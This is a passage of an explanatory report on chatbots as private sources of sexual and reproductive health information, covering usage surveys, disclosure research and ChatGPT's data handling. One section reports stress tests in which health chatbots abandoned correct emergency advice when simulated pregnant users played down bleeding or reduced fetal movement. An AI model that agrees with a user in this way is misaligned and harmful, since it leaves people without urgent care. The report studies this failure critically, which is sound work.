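# Chatbots as a private source of sexual and reproductive health information: are they safer or riskier?

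## What people ask chatbots and what "safer" means

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, are conversational AI products built for any subject rather than specifically for health. People ask them all sorts of medical questions, many about sexual and reproductive health (SRH), which covers contraception, sexually transmitted infections (STIs), menstruation, fertility, pregnancy, abortion, menopause and sexual function. Some are questions they would never ask a doctor, partner or relative. Supporters of chatbots say this benefits health because asking a question in private is better than never asking it. Critics point to wrong answers, stored conversations and clinic visits that never happen.

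In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 26-year-old man finds a small, painless sore on his penis. He has a girlfriend, but he slept with someone else three weeks ago. He will not tell her, and his doctor also treats his parents, so he describes the sore to a chatbot and asks whether it could be an ingrown hair. It could, but it could also be the first sign of syphilis, a bacterial infection that a clinic can usually detect with a blood test and cure with penicillin. If it is syphilis, the sore will heal within weeks without treatment, and he may well conclude that it was an ingrown hair. The untreated infection will stay in his body and can damage his heart and brain years later.

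### How a chatbot produces an answer

Action Canada (2025), a sexual health organisation, describes a chatbot as a computer program designed to hold human-like conversations when people give it prompts. Current chatbots use a large language model (LLM), which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When the man sends his message, the program feeds it to the model together with the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program picks one and adds it, repeating the process until the reply is complete. Developers also train the model further, using human ratings and written rules, to make its replies more helpful and to steer it away from content they prohibit. Many products can also search the web and draw on the pages they find.

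The reply therefore depends heavily on what the man types. If he leaves out the other partner, or calls the sore a pimple, the model bases its answer on that. It cannot take a blood sample, and its writing is just as fluent when the content is wrong. Purpose-built chatbots differ in that an organisation makes each one for a single health subject, usually with content that experts have checked, so good results for one kind of chatbot are not evidence about the other.

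### What people ask

The largest record of health questions comes from Microsoft. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to sort more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026. About 40% were requests for general health information. Nearly one in five were about personal symptoms, test results or conditions, and one in seven of those concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or partner. Personal questions rose in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. The classification has no category for sexual and reproductive health, so it cannot show how many people asked about a sore or a late period. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions worded as general ones are about personal worries. For example, a man with a sore might ask only what syphilis looks like.

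People outside rich countries also ask chatbots about health. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health accounted for 7.7% of the 202,590 conversations, and 60% of the volunteers had asked about it at least once. The volunteers were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, so they are probably more comfortable with chatbots than other people in their countries.

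The evidence on SRH comes from much smaller studies. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 Americans assigned female at birth who had asked general-purpose chatbots SRH questions. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Their topics included emergency contraception, a failed sterilisation, perimenopause, hormone therapy and abortion law. One had asked, "Can HPV ever be cured?" (HPV is a common sexually transmitted virus, some types of which cause cancer). Another, in the middle of an abortion at home, had asked how much bleeding should worry her. The HPV question has a standard answer, but the answer about bleeding depends on the person's body, and delay could be dangerous.

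Mina, Ghadban and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots as ‘pocket doctors’*, surveyed 525 female university students in Lebanon. About 44% had used AI chatbots for menstrual problems, 33% for polycystic ovary syndrome (a hormonal condition that disturbs periods), 23% for vaginal discharge or infections and 15% for STIs. In Nepal, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) sorted exchanges with a chatbot into 32 topics. The most common were menstruation (13.5%) and sex (11.6%), while contraceptives made up 8% and abortion 4.6%. Sexual dysfunction made up only 0.3%, and sexual violence hardly appeared. Neither problem is that rare, so the low counts may mean that people avoid some subjects even with a chatbot.

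This research largely leaves out men like the one with the sore, because the American interviews and the Lebanese survey excluded them by design.

### How many people ask, and why

Three independent polls suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of American adults use AI for health information. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% said they ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) puts the share at one in four, based on a survey of 5,660 adults by the polling company Gallup in late 2025. Use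 is also growing. In a second poll by KFF (2026), from May, 29% used AI tools for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

None of the three asked about SRH separately. They did ask about motives close to shame, in different words and of different groups.

| Survey | Reason offered | Result | Percentage of whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | To get health information "you are uncomfortable talking about" | 18% | All US adults |
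| KFF | More comfortable looking up health topics privately (a "major reason") | 36% | Adults who used AI for health in the past year (458 respondents) |
| West Health | "I was too embarrassed to talk to a person" | 18% | Adults who used AI for health in the past 30 days |
| West Health | "I felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past" | 21% | Adults who used AI for health in the past 30 days |

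The two 18% figures are shares of different groups. Pew's is 18% of all adults, or a little over half of the 34% who use chatbots for health, while Gallup's is 18% of recent users only. (The online data table, West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)*, has 19% for embarrassment and 22% for dismissal, each a point higher.) Wording probably explains much of the gap between the surveys, because far more people are uncomfortable with a subject than are too embarrassed to talk to anyone about it. Pew also asked about use at any time, and Gallup about the past month. Depending on the question, somewhere between a fifth and a half of those who use AI for health give a reason of this kind.

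Multiplying Gallup's 18% by its one in four would not give an accurate share of the whole population. West Health equates that quarter with 66 million adults, but the same release equates the 14% of recent users who skipped a visit because of AI advice with about 14 million, which implies about 100 million recent users rather than 66 million. The term "AI" is also broad here. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Gallup's own account of the survey, Raynes and Maese report that 61% of recent users had used general chatbots and 55% had used AI inside web search, such as Google's summaries.

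In all of these polls, more users cited speed than embarrassment as a reason for asking chatbots. Among Gallup's recent users, 71% wanted answers quickly, and 65% of KFF's users called quick advice a major reason. Embarrassment may matter somewhat more for intimate subjects. Of the Lebanese students, 43% cited embarrassment and 33% fear of judgment, though 71% cited saving time. That questionnaire circulated through student groups and personal networks, and more than half of respondents were in health-related fields, so the percentages cannot be generalized to all young Lebanese women.

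Figures from companies with a commercial interest deserve much less weight. Asda Online Doctor's *The risky rise of AI medical advice* reports a British survey in which 45% of men and 33% of women had used AI for sexual health advice, and 22% of those users were too embarrassed to speak to friends or family. The firm sells online consultations, which compete directly with chatbots. Its figure for men covers sexual health alone, yet it exceeds the share of American adults who told Pew they used chatbots for any of the eight health reasons in its survey.

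Chatbot users are not mainly people without access to doctors. Pew found use among 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults, and among 44% of adults under 30 and 17% of those 65 or older. This matters for safety because a person with a doctor and insurance gives up something different by asking a chatbot than a person with neither.

### What "safer" means

A chatbot is safer, in the sense used here, if it leads to fewer bad outcomes than what the person would have done without it, whether that is asking no one, using a search engine, or turning to a relative, a helpline or a clinician. The accuracy of an answer doesn't by itself determine whether the chatbot is safer. If the man would otherwise have done nothing, a chatbot that tells him the sore is an ingrown hair makes no difference, because his infection would have gone untreated anyway. If he would otherwise have gone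 to a clinic on Monday, the same answer means he misses treatment that would have cured him.

The bad outcomes are of several kinds:

- **Untreated illness.** Syphilis is one example. Chlamydia, which often causes no symptoms, can scar the fallopian tubes and leave a woman infertile.
- **Wrong treatment.** A person may take leftover antibiotics for a viral infection, or stop a medicine that was working.
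- **Unintended pregnancy.** Emergency contraceptive pills work less well the later a woman takes them, so even a day lost to bad advice counts.
- **Exposure to family.** A partner or parent may read the conversation on a shared phone or account.
- **Exposure to the law.** Where abortion is a crime, a stored conversation may become evidence.
- **Distress.** A frightening and mistaken reply can cause weeks of worry, and a clumsy one can bring back an assault.

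Interviewees in the study by Kaleva and colleagues raised several of these fears and added harassment and stigma, the social disapproval that makes people hide a condition. A fair comparison multiplies the chance of each harm by its seriousness, because simply counting outcomes would treat a bad night's sleep as equal to infertility. It then adds up the results for the chatbot and compares the total with that of the alternative source.

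Whether a chatbot makes people safer can depend on what they would have done without it. Suppose 100 men have an early syphilis sore, and the chatbot's replies lead half of them to get tested. If 60 would otherwise have told no one and 40 would have been tested at a clinic, the chatbot raises the number tested from 40 to 50. If 20 would have told no one and 80 would have been tested, it lowers the number from 80 to 50. These figures are made up, but they show why a study that scores a chatbot's replies can't determine whether it makes users safer without also estimating what they would have done otherwise.

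### The argument for chatbots

Parts of the case for chatbots appear throughout the research. The introduction to *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, a study of chatbot answers about STIs, cites earlier work in which chatbots gave people immediate, private and non-judgmental access to information. A participant in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), which concerns a menstrual health chatbot in Pakistan, explained that a woman who sees a doctor with her mother present will hesitate to ask questions. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a British study, one interviewee expected people to feel less shame about sexual health "because they're talking to a robot". Written out in full, the argument has eight premises:

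1. Shame keeps people from asking about SRH.
2. A chatbot removes enough of the shame for them to ask.
3. The conversation stays private.
4. The answer is correct.
5. The answer is direct, without refusal or evasion.
6. The answer is adequate without a clinician.
7. People act on the answer well.
8. The alternative source would have served them worse.

The argument needs most of these premises to hold for the same person in the same conversation. If each held independently for nine people in ten, all eight would hold for only about 43 people in 100 (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). In practice, the premises are unlikely to be independent. The people who feel the most shame may also have the worst alternatives, which would strengthen the case for chatbots, but they may be the least willing to go to a clinic when a chatbot tells them to, which would weaken it.

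Some of the premises don't have to hold in every case. No reply can replace the man's blood test, so the sixth fails for him, but a reply that gets him to a clinic is still useful, and the argument then depends on the seventh. If shame was never what held him back, the chatbot may still save him time, but he would probably have asked somebody else anyway, which makes the eighth harder to defend. A privacy failure doesn't make the medical advice worse, but it adds a separate harm that could outweigh the benefit for some people. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with shame and what people disclose when they feel less of it.

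## How freedom from judgment changes what people disclose

Studies of patients and clinicians provide fairly good evidence that shame keeps people from asking about sexual and reproductive health. Decades of research on computers and sex surveys bear on whether a chatbot removes enough of that shame for people to ask, but there is much less research on the general-purpose chatbots that people now use.

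### What patients keep from clinicians

Patients often hide things from doctors and nurses. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) surveyed two groups of US adults online in 2015, one of 2,011 people with an average age of 36 and one of 2,499 people aged 50 or older. They asked whether people had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as that they ate badly, took someone else's prescription medicine or disagreed with the advice. In the younger group, 81% had withheld at least one of these, compared with 61% in the older group. Women and younger people were more likely to have done so.

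None of the seven items concerned sex. The same surveys also covered depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault, which Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, analysed separately. Among survivors of sexual assault, 29% in the younger sample and 42% in the older had avoided telling a clinician about it. For abuse the figure was 42% in both. The reasons people gave differed from those for everyday matters such as diet:

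| Reason for not telling the clinician | Everyday matters (younger / older sample) | Depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or assault (younger / older sample) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embarrassment | 61% / 50% | 73% / 71% |
| Not wanting a judgment or lecture | 82% / 64% | 66% / 53% |
| Not wanting to take a difficult next step | 33% / 35% | 62% / 51% |
| Not wanting it in the medical record | 35% / 31% | 57% / 53% |

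The percentages are shares of the times people withheld something, and respondents could choose several reasons. Embarrassment ranked third for everyday matters and first for more serious ones. Neither sample was representative of the country, and people may misremember why they kept quiet years ago. However, the two groups gave similar answers despite differing a lot in age.

A chatbot can address only some of these reasons. It spares people the embarrassment of telling someone face to face, but it doesn't make the next step easier, which for the man with the sore means a blood test and probably a conversation with his girlfriend. Levy and colleagues found that, for everyday matters, the second most common reason was not wanting to hear how harmful the behaviour was (76% and 61%). A chatbot could spare people that only by leaving out something they need to know.

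### What people tell a computer

Researchers who study sexual behaviour had to deal with respondents' embarrassment long before chatbots existed. One solution was the audio computer-assisted self-interview, in which respondents hear recorded questions through headphones and key in their answers. In the best-known test of this method, published in 1998, Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents in a US survey of adolescent males to answer by computer or on a paper questionnaire. Estimated rates of sex between males, injection drug use, and sex with people who inject drugs were at least three times as high in the computer group as in the paper group.

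POZ's *Say What*, a news item in an HIV magazine, concluded from an experiment that boys are more at ease confessing to a computer than to a person. But the experiment compared the computer with a paper form that boys also filled in by themselves, so the gain in disclosure must have come from something besides the absence of an interviewer. Anyone who picks up a paper form can read the answers, and a weak reader may cope better with spoken questions. A typed chat saved on a phone lacks both the privacy and the spoken questions.

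Comparisons with a live interviewer give a weaker and less consistent result. Phoo, Lobo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes*, reviewed 21 papers from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. People reported having several sexual partners more often to the computer in 10 of 14 comparisons, about equally often in two and less often in two. An earlier synthesis described in the review, of 48 mostly American and European studies, found more reporting of sensitive behaviour on computers than on paper. Another, of 15 studies, found that audio computer interviews drew more reports than other methods in Asia, in urban areas and among people with at least a secondary education, but not in every setting. The difference can also be much smaller than Turner's. In one study that Phoo and colleagues mention, 33% of women reported anal sex to a computer and 24% to an interviewer.

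People may report a behaviour more often to a computer than to an interviewer without reporting it more accurately. In *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, 139 women and 259 men joining an HIV trial near Mombasa, Kenya, many of them sex workers, answered the same questions on a computer and face to face. Among the men, 8.9% told the computer that they had been raped and 3.9% told the interviewer, while 10.8% reported injection drug use to the computer and 2.3% to the interviewer. Those differences fit the idea that people are franker with a machine. But 49% of the women told the computer they had *paid* for sex, against 6% face to face, probably because many who sold sex misunderstood the question. An interviewer would probably have noticed. Participants also reported sex work and anal sex less often to the computer. Both were among the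 behaviours that the trial was recruiting for, so some participants may have exaggerated them to the staff in order to get in.

The setting also affects what people disclose. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 adolescents in Minnesota admitted to more on paper than on a computer, and those who sat at computers very close to classmates admitted to least. A randomised trial in rural South Africa, *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*, found that people who entered their own answers reported more socially undesirable sexual behaviour but also left more questions blank. Unlike a survey researcher, who can see those blanks, a chatbot receives only what the user chose to type.

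In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of disclosing, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), a study of health chatbots, cites the experiment as a reason to expect that users will mention symptoms to a chatbot that they would hide from a clinician. The experiment gives that expectation some support, since the groups differed only in who they believed was listening. But it doesn't show that the same people would type a question about a genital sore into a commercial chatbot at home.

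### Do chatbots have the same effect?

*Chatbots to Improve Sexual and Reproductive Health* (Mills, Mangone and colleagues, 2023), the broadest review of SRH chatbots, concluded that people value a space that is anonymous and free of judgment. Published just as the technology was changing, it is a realist synthesis, a review of why something works, for whom and in what circumstances. It drew on 39 sources about SRH chatbots and 19 from other fields. Its evidence that people disclose more to chatbots than to humans came mainly from mental health care. The evidence on SRH chatbots is also thinner than it looks, because 11 of the 39 sources were website articles.

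The chatbots in the synthesis ranged from rule-based programs, in which the user picks a prepared question and receives a prepared answer, to programs that interpret free text. The last search took place in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the review can support the general idea that a machine feels less judgmental but provides little evidence about products like ChatGPT. A person who taps "STI symptoms" on a menu discloses very little, while the man with the sore has to describe his situation.

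Mills and colleagues also identified people who don't get this benefit. Where any talk about sex is taboo, talking to a machine about it may be too, and people without a private phone can't count on anonymity. Adolescent girls in India were much less likely than boys to use a chatbot meant for both. Shame may be part of the reason, but girls there are also less likely to own a phone.

*Designing Around Stigma* describes a menstrual health chatbot built for WhatsApp in Lahore after design workshops with 30 college women. It runs on an LLM with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that the model answers from passages fetched from a set of documents, in this case selected by a gynaecologist. After a pilot with seven students, 13 women used it for two weeks and sent 403 messages, about two a day each. They asked things they hesitated to ask family or friends, and some came to see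 suffering that others had dismissed as "normal" as a health problem worth attention. They often checked the replies with other people or on Google afterwards. For these women, the chatbot seems to have been a place to start, and it didn't stop them from talking to others.

The study shows that users ask such questions, but with 13 users and no comparison group, it can't show how many would otherwise have gone unasked. It is also unclear how far the result applies to general-purpose chatbots. The women in Lahore used a tool that local researchers had designed with students from a college like their own and that could process Urdu written in Latin letters, both of which may have made it easier to trust.

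Only the Lebanese survey by Mina and colleagues deals directly with general-purpose chatbots. The women who gave fear of judgment as a reason for using them were on average about 1.2 years younger than those who didn't, a noticeable gap in a group averaging 22 years old. Yet only 22% of all respondents named a chatbot as their first choice for medical advice, while 44% named a health professional and 32% a search engine. More than half saw privacy as a barrier to using chatbots. The survey recorded the women's stated motives but not what they typed, so it can't show whether those who feared judgment told the chatbot more than they would have told a doctor.

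When asked to imagine a symptom, people are also more likely to choose a medical chatbot over a doctor if the symptom is both sexual and embarrassing, and those who prefer chatbots think they would seek advice sooner that way. Most people still prefer a doctor, whatever the complaint. They expect seeing a doctor to be more embarrassing, but also more accurate, trustworthy and confidential. Threats and Gray, in *Acceptability and Use of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Chatbots*, surveyed 285 lesbian, bisexual and queer women of colour in the United States in 2020 and 2021. About 80% would accept a chatbot for assessing their risk of an STI, but only 48% for cervical cancer. Embarrassment could explain that gap, but so could the feeling that cancer is too serious for a chatbot. The survey ended more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so few of the women can have had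 anything like it in mind.

In *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), a representative Dutch sample of 1,388 people read written scenarios and were less inclined to use a chatbot for highly sensitive conditions than for less sensitive ones. Every scenario involved a chatbot, so the experiment didn't test whether people prefer chatbots to doctors for sensitive conditions. Someone may dislike telling a chatbot about an eating disorder and dislike telling a doctor even more. In the examples the researchers give, the imagined patient has also just seen a doctor or psychologist, and so has already told a human. Such scenarios leave out people who have told nobody, who matter most to the argument for chatbots.

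### Mentioning a symptom and describing it

A person can be willing to raise a subject and still say too little about it. Suppose a man types, "Small bump on my penis, is it an ingrown hair?" The chatbot has reduced his shame enough for him to ask a question he would never put to the family doctor. But he hasn't mentioned that the bump is an open sore, that it doesn't hurt or that he slept with someone new three weeks ago, the details that point to syphilis.

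Experiments conflict on whether people disclose more when they are free from judgment. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of LLM tools for improving health habits, participants who kept a diary with the system said they shared more with it, including about a bereavement, than they would with other people. One said sharing was easy "because it is not an actual person". Nobody checked whether they would have told a friend less.

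The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment that found people disclose less to a chatbot than to a doctor. Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read the report. Reports for the chatbot averaged 229 characters, about a tenth shorter than the 256 for the doctor. They were also less suitable for triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care). The effect appeared even among participants who had the symptoms at the time. The researchers suspect that people put less effort into explaining their case to a machine because they doubt it can grasp what is particular to them.

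Headaches and flu carry little shame, so the participants had little embarrassment for the chatbot to relieve. People with a genital sore would feel freer to mention it to a chatbot but would also tend to write less about it, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger. If twice as many people mention a symptom to a chatbot as to a doctor, the chatbot will still receive more usable descriptions unless the usable share falls by half or more. Making descriptions a tenth shorter probably reduces that share by much less than half. But length is a crude measure, because the missing words could be the ones about a new partner.

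People also leave things out without meaning to. In *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish interview study, both patients and health professionals said that patients don't always know what information an assessment requires. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* describes an Oxford trial in which participants also gave chatbots incomplete information. Removing embarrassment doesn't solve this problem, because someone who doesn't know that syphilis sores are painless has no reason to mention that his sore doesn't hurt.

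Questions from the chatbot can help. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a 2026 review, describes a Chinese trial of a system that interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a specialist. The analysis included 2,069 participants. Specialists had shorter consultations and found the system's reports more helpful than control reports, although the control reports gave only age and sex. The review also covers a small nonrandomized study in which an AI system for spine patients recorded more complete histories. Developers built both systems to take histories. A general-purpose chatbot may ask about pain and partners before it answers the question about ingrown hairs, or it may just answer. If it does ask, the man has another chance to be candid, and the lack of a human listener could help him most at that point.

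### What "judgment-free" can mean

People who call a chatbot judgment-free may mean that no human is watching, that its replies are respectful, or that it never tells them they are wrong. The same product usually has all three qualities, but they affect safety differently.

#### No human is watching

Survey experiments and the work of Lucas and colleagues provide the best evidence that people disclose more when they believe nobody is there. The belief itself changes their behaviour, and it can be false, for instance when the company keeps a user's conversation and its staff can read it.

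The belief that no one is judging may also be incomplete. *Designing Around Stigma* reports that some of the women in Lahore thought of the chatbot as male or female, and that this affected how comfortable they were with intimate questions because of religious ideas about modesty. They knew they were writing to software, but an imagined man can apparently cause some of the same discomfort as a real one. A developer could probably reduce this discomfort with a different name or voice.

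#### The wording is respectful

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that AI replies were rated about one standard deviation higher for empathy than physicians' replies. If the ratings followed a normal curve, the average AI reply would score higher than about 84% of the physicians' replies. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared ChatGPT's answers with physicians' answers to patients on a public online forum and found differences that may explain such ratings. ChatGPT's answers were less directive and had more validation, non-judgmental language and praise for seeking help. Doctors may well be terser with strangers on a forum than with patients in a clinic, where the gap could be smaller.

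Participants in the same study rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of the actual author. People may find it easier to confide in a machine but still value kindness more when they think it comes from a human.

A warm tone doesn't mean the advice is good. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, reports that replies rated as more empathetic sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. Less directive language is also a problem when someone needs a clear instruction. The man with the sore needs to be told "Get a syphilis test this week", not the gentler "You might consider speaking to someone if it worries you".

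Two papers on a tool called OpenBloom suggest that polite wording does little about stigma. Users submit an article about reproductive health, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, the kind of model behind a general-purpose chatbot, summarises it and writes multiple-choice questions meant to make them reflect. Unlike a chatbot, the tool doesn't give advice. Hua, Daruka and colleagues (2026) tested it in *OpenBloom* with 34 young adults, mostly students and mostly women, who each chose four articles. Hong, Hua and colleagues (2027) report in *'OpenBloom'* that, in the survey, participants found the questions relevant and very rarely offensive.

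Participants were more critical in the interviews. Five said that the questions often just rephrased the article, and some compared them to an attention check. Participants also said that correctness was "not enough" for a sensitive subject. One woman remembered her mother telling her to wash her hair during her period because menstruation made a person "dirty". A question about the length of the menstrual cycle can be accurate and polite without addressing that belief. Some participants wanted the tool to be mildly provocative. These were healthy volunteers reading articles, and a frightened person with a symptom may not welcome a challenge. Even so, the result counts against assuming that an inoffensive reply has dealt with shame.

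#### The user is never contradicted

A chatbot that never says "No, that's not right" may feel safer than a doctor who does, because being corrected can feel like being judged. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Training on human ratings contributes to it, because people tend to rate agreement highly.

Mittal and colleagues found dangerous replies in conversations that touched on pregnancy when they tested three WhatsApp health services, which covered lung rehabilitation in India, hearing in South Africa, and diabetes and lifestyle coaching for women in Kenya. The services were purpose-built, but the researchers ran them on general-purpose models from the ChatGPT or Claude families as well as on MedGemma, an open model with medical training. Another LLM played the users, with personalities and circumstances that local experts had checked against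 real conversations. Across more than 5,000 turns, the services typically recognised an emergency at first, then backed off when the simulated user played it down without adding any medical facts. When a pregnant user attributed her vaginal bleeding to recent sex, one service accepted that it was "not a problem". Another user was 32 weeks pregnant and her baby was moving less. She said that babies sleep a lot, and the chatbot agreed that this "can be normal". Both symptoms needed immediate medical attention.

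The researchers had instructed the simulated users to push back, so these failures don't indicate how often real conversations go wrong in this way. But real people often play down symptoms because they are afraid, can't afford care or don't want to lose a day's pay. They may also do it out of shame, in which case the people whom a chatbot most helps to speak up could also be the most likely to persuade it to drop good advice. Mittal and colleagues also cite research showing that training a model to be warmer makes it more sycophantic. If so, making a chatbot more comforting to embarrassed users could make it less safe for them.

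A chatbot can also go along with a false belief that the user doesn't argue for but assumes in a question. For example, a woman might ask, "My boyfriend always pulls out, so we can't give each other anything. Do I still need the pill?" A chatbot could correctly answer that around one in five couples who rely on withdrawal conceive within a year, so a more reliable method makes sense, without correcting her belief about infection. Withdrawal gives little protection against infection because the fluid released before ejaculation can carry HIV and gonorrhoea, and syphilis, herpes and HPV can spread through skin contact.

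A reply that discusses only the pill would be accurate but would leave her believing that she can't catch anything. She might take the omission as confirmation and stop using condoms once she has started the pill. A better reply would answer her question and add that withdrawal doesn't prevent infections, that condoms greatly reduce the risk of many of them, and that she and her boyfriend could both get tested. It can correct her without reproach, since many people believe the same thing.

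She may then object that they have done it this way for two years and neither of them has ever had a symptom. In the tests by Mittal and colleagues, this kind of pushback led the services to change their answers. But chlamydia often causes no symptoms, so two years without any can't rule it out, and the service should still advise testing.

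## What kinds of privacy a chatbot gives

The third premise of the argument for chatbots is that the conversation stays private. Whether it does depends on who might want to read it. The man with the sore may want to keep his question from his girlfriend, the company that runs the chatbot, advertisers and data thieves, or courts and the police. If he uses a chatbot on his own phone, his question is quite safe from his girlfriend, much less safe from the company, and barely protected from a prosecutor with a warrant.

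Anonymity means the listener cannot tell who is speaking, as when someone calls a helpline without giving a name. Confidentiality means the listener knows who is speaking but has a duty not to pass on what they say, as a doctor does. A signed-in chatbot user has neither in full, because the company has their name or email address and must protect their information only as far as its own terms and general privacy law require.

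### People nearby

For someone with a phone of his own, asking a chatbot is more discreet than going to a clinic. Nobody sees him in the waiting room, and no paperwork reaches his family. (In the United States, where young adults can stay on a parent's health insurance until they turn 26, an insurer may send the parent a statement that lists an STI test.)

Shared phones and accounts remove much of this advantage. Kaleva and colleagues interviewed someone who shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. The interviewee found it funny, but a woman who had used a shared account to ask about an abortion, or about an infection she caught from someone else, might have been in danger. Memory, a feature that saves details from one chat for use in later ones, makes such leaks more likely. Users have to delete saved memories separately from chats, so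 clearing the chat history may not be enough.

Some users have asked for better protection. In *Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user described families who share a device or account and proposed chats that open only with a passcode or face recognition. Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was building something similar. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* now describes locked chats, which stay saved but don't appear in the sidebar, search results, notifications or previews. The feature may not yet be available to everyone.

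A lock works better against a curious flatmate than against a controlling partner, who can demand the PIN and may treat the lock as proof of a secret. A temporary chat leaves less to find because it never enters the history, but the user can't go back to it later, for instance to reread a list of warning signs after an abortion. Neither option helps if the partner has installed spyware that records the screen. For someone in that position, a call from a friend's phone may be more private than any chatbot on her own phone.

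Employers can also get access to chats. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), administrators of a business account can read what its users type, so a work account is a poor choice for private questions, such as one about a late period.

### From the phone to the company's servers

When the man presses send, his question goes to the company that runs the chatbot. ChatGPT is a useful example because 11 of the 18 people in the study by Kaleva and colleagues used it more than any other chatbot. OpenAI collects what he types and uploads, along with his name, contact details, date of birth and any payment information. It also records his IP address, the time, device identifiers and his approximate location, so leaving his name out of the message does little to hide him from OpenAI.

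OpenAI saves the chat to his history, and on personal accounts it may use his chats to train its models unless he switches off the setting "Improve the model for everyone". Even with the setting off, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if he gives a reply in it a thumbs up or thumbs down, an exception many users probably miss. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a stranger could see his question, though the chance is very small. Kaleva and colleagues point out that removing a person's data from a trained model is nearly impossible without training it again.

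TechSpot reports that OpenAI staff can also review chats that its software flags as possibly involving dangerous behaviour. If they find an imminent and credible risk to someone else, the company may contact the police. A man's question about a sore is unlikely to trigger this, but a threat against the woman he blames for it might.

If he deletes the chat, it disappears from his account immediately. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from his account. If he uploaded a picture of the sore and ChatGPT saved it to his file library, deleting the chat won't remove the picture.

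| Type of chat | Visible to someone holding the unlocked phone | Used for training | How long OpenAI keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Yes, in the history | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Locked | Hidden until the user unlocks it | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary | Not in the history | No | Up to 30 days |

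The legal and security exceptions apply to all three. A locked chat hides the question from the man's girlfriend, but OpenAI keeps it for as long as any other chat. If he is worried about the company, a temporary chat is the better choice. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* confirms that these chats are not used for training, even if he lets them use his saved memories. If he later saves the chat, the ordinary rules apply.

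### ChatGPT's health feature

OpenAI also has a health feature that lets users connect their medical records, and its terms changed during 2026. In January, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health as a separate space and promised not to train its models on conversations there. Testers had more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space, so in July OpenAI let users draw on connected records anywhere in ChatGPT. It still promised, in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), not to train on conversations that used those records, whatever the user's settings.

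By 19 November, OpenAI had narrowed its promise. Under its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company doesn't train on the connected records themselves, but it may train on conversations that refer to them, "depending on your ChatGPT settings". A woman who connected her records in July because of the earlier promise now has to opt out to keep the same protection. The notice also allows ChatGPT to send updates when new records arrive. If these updates appear on her lock screen, her family could learn about a pregnancy test before she tells them.

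These special terms cover the man with the sore only if he connects his records. Otherwise, his question counts as an ordinary chat, even though it is about his health.

### What privacy law adds

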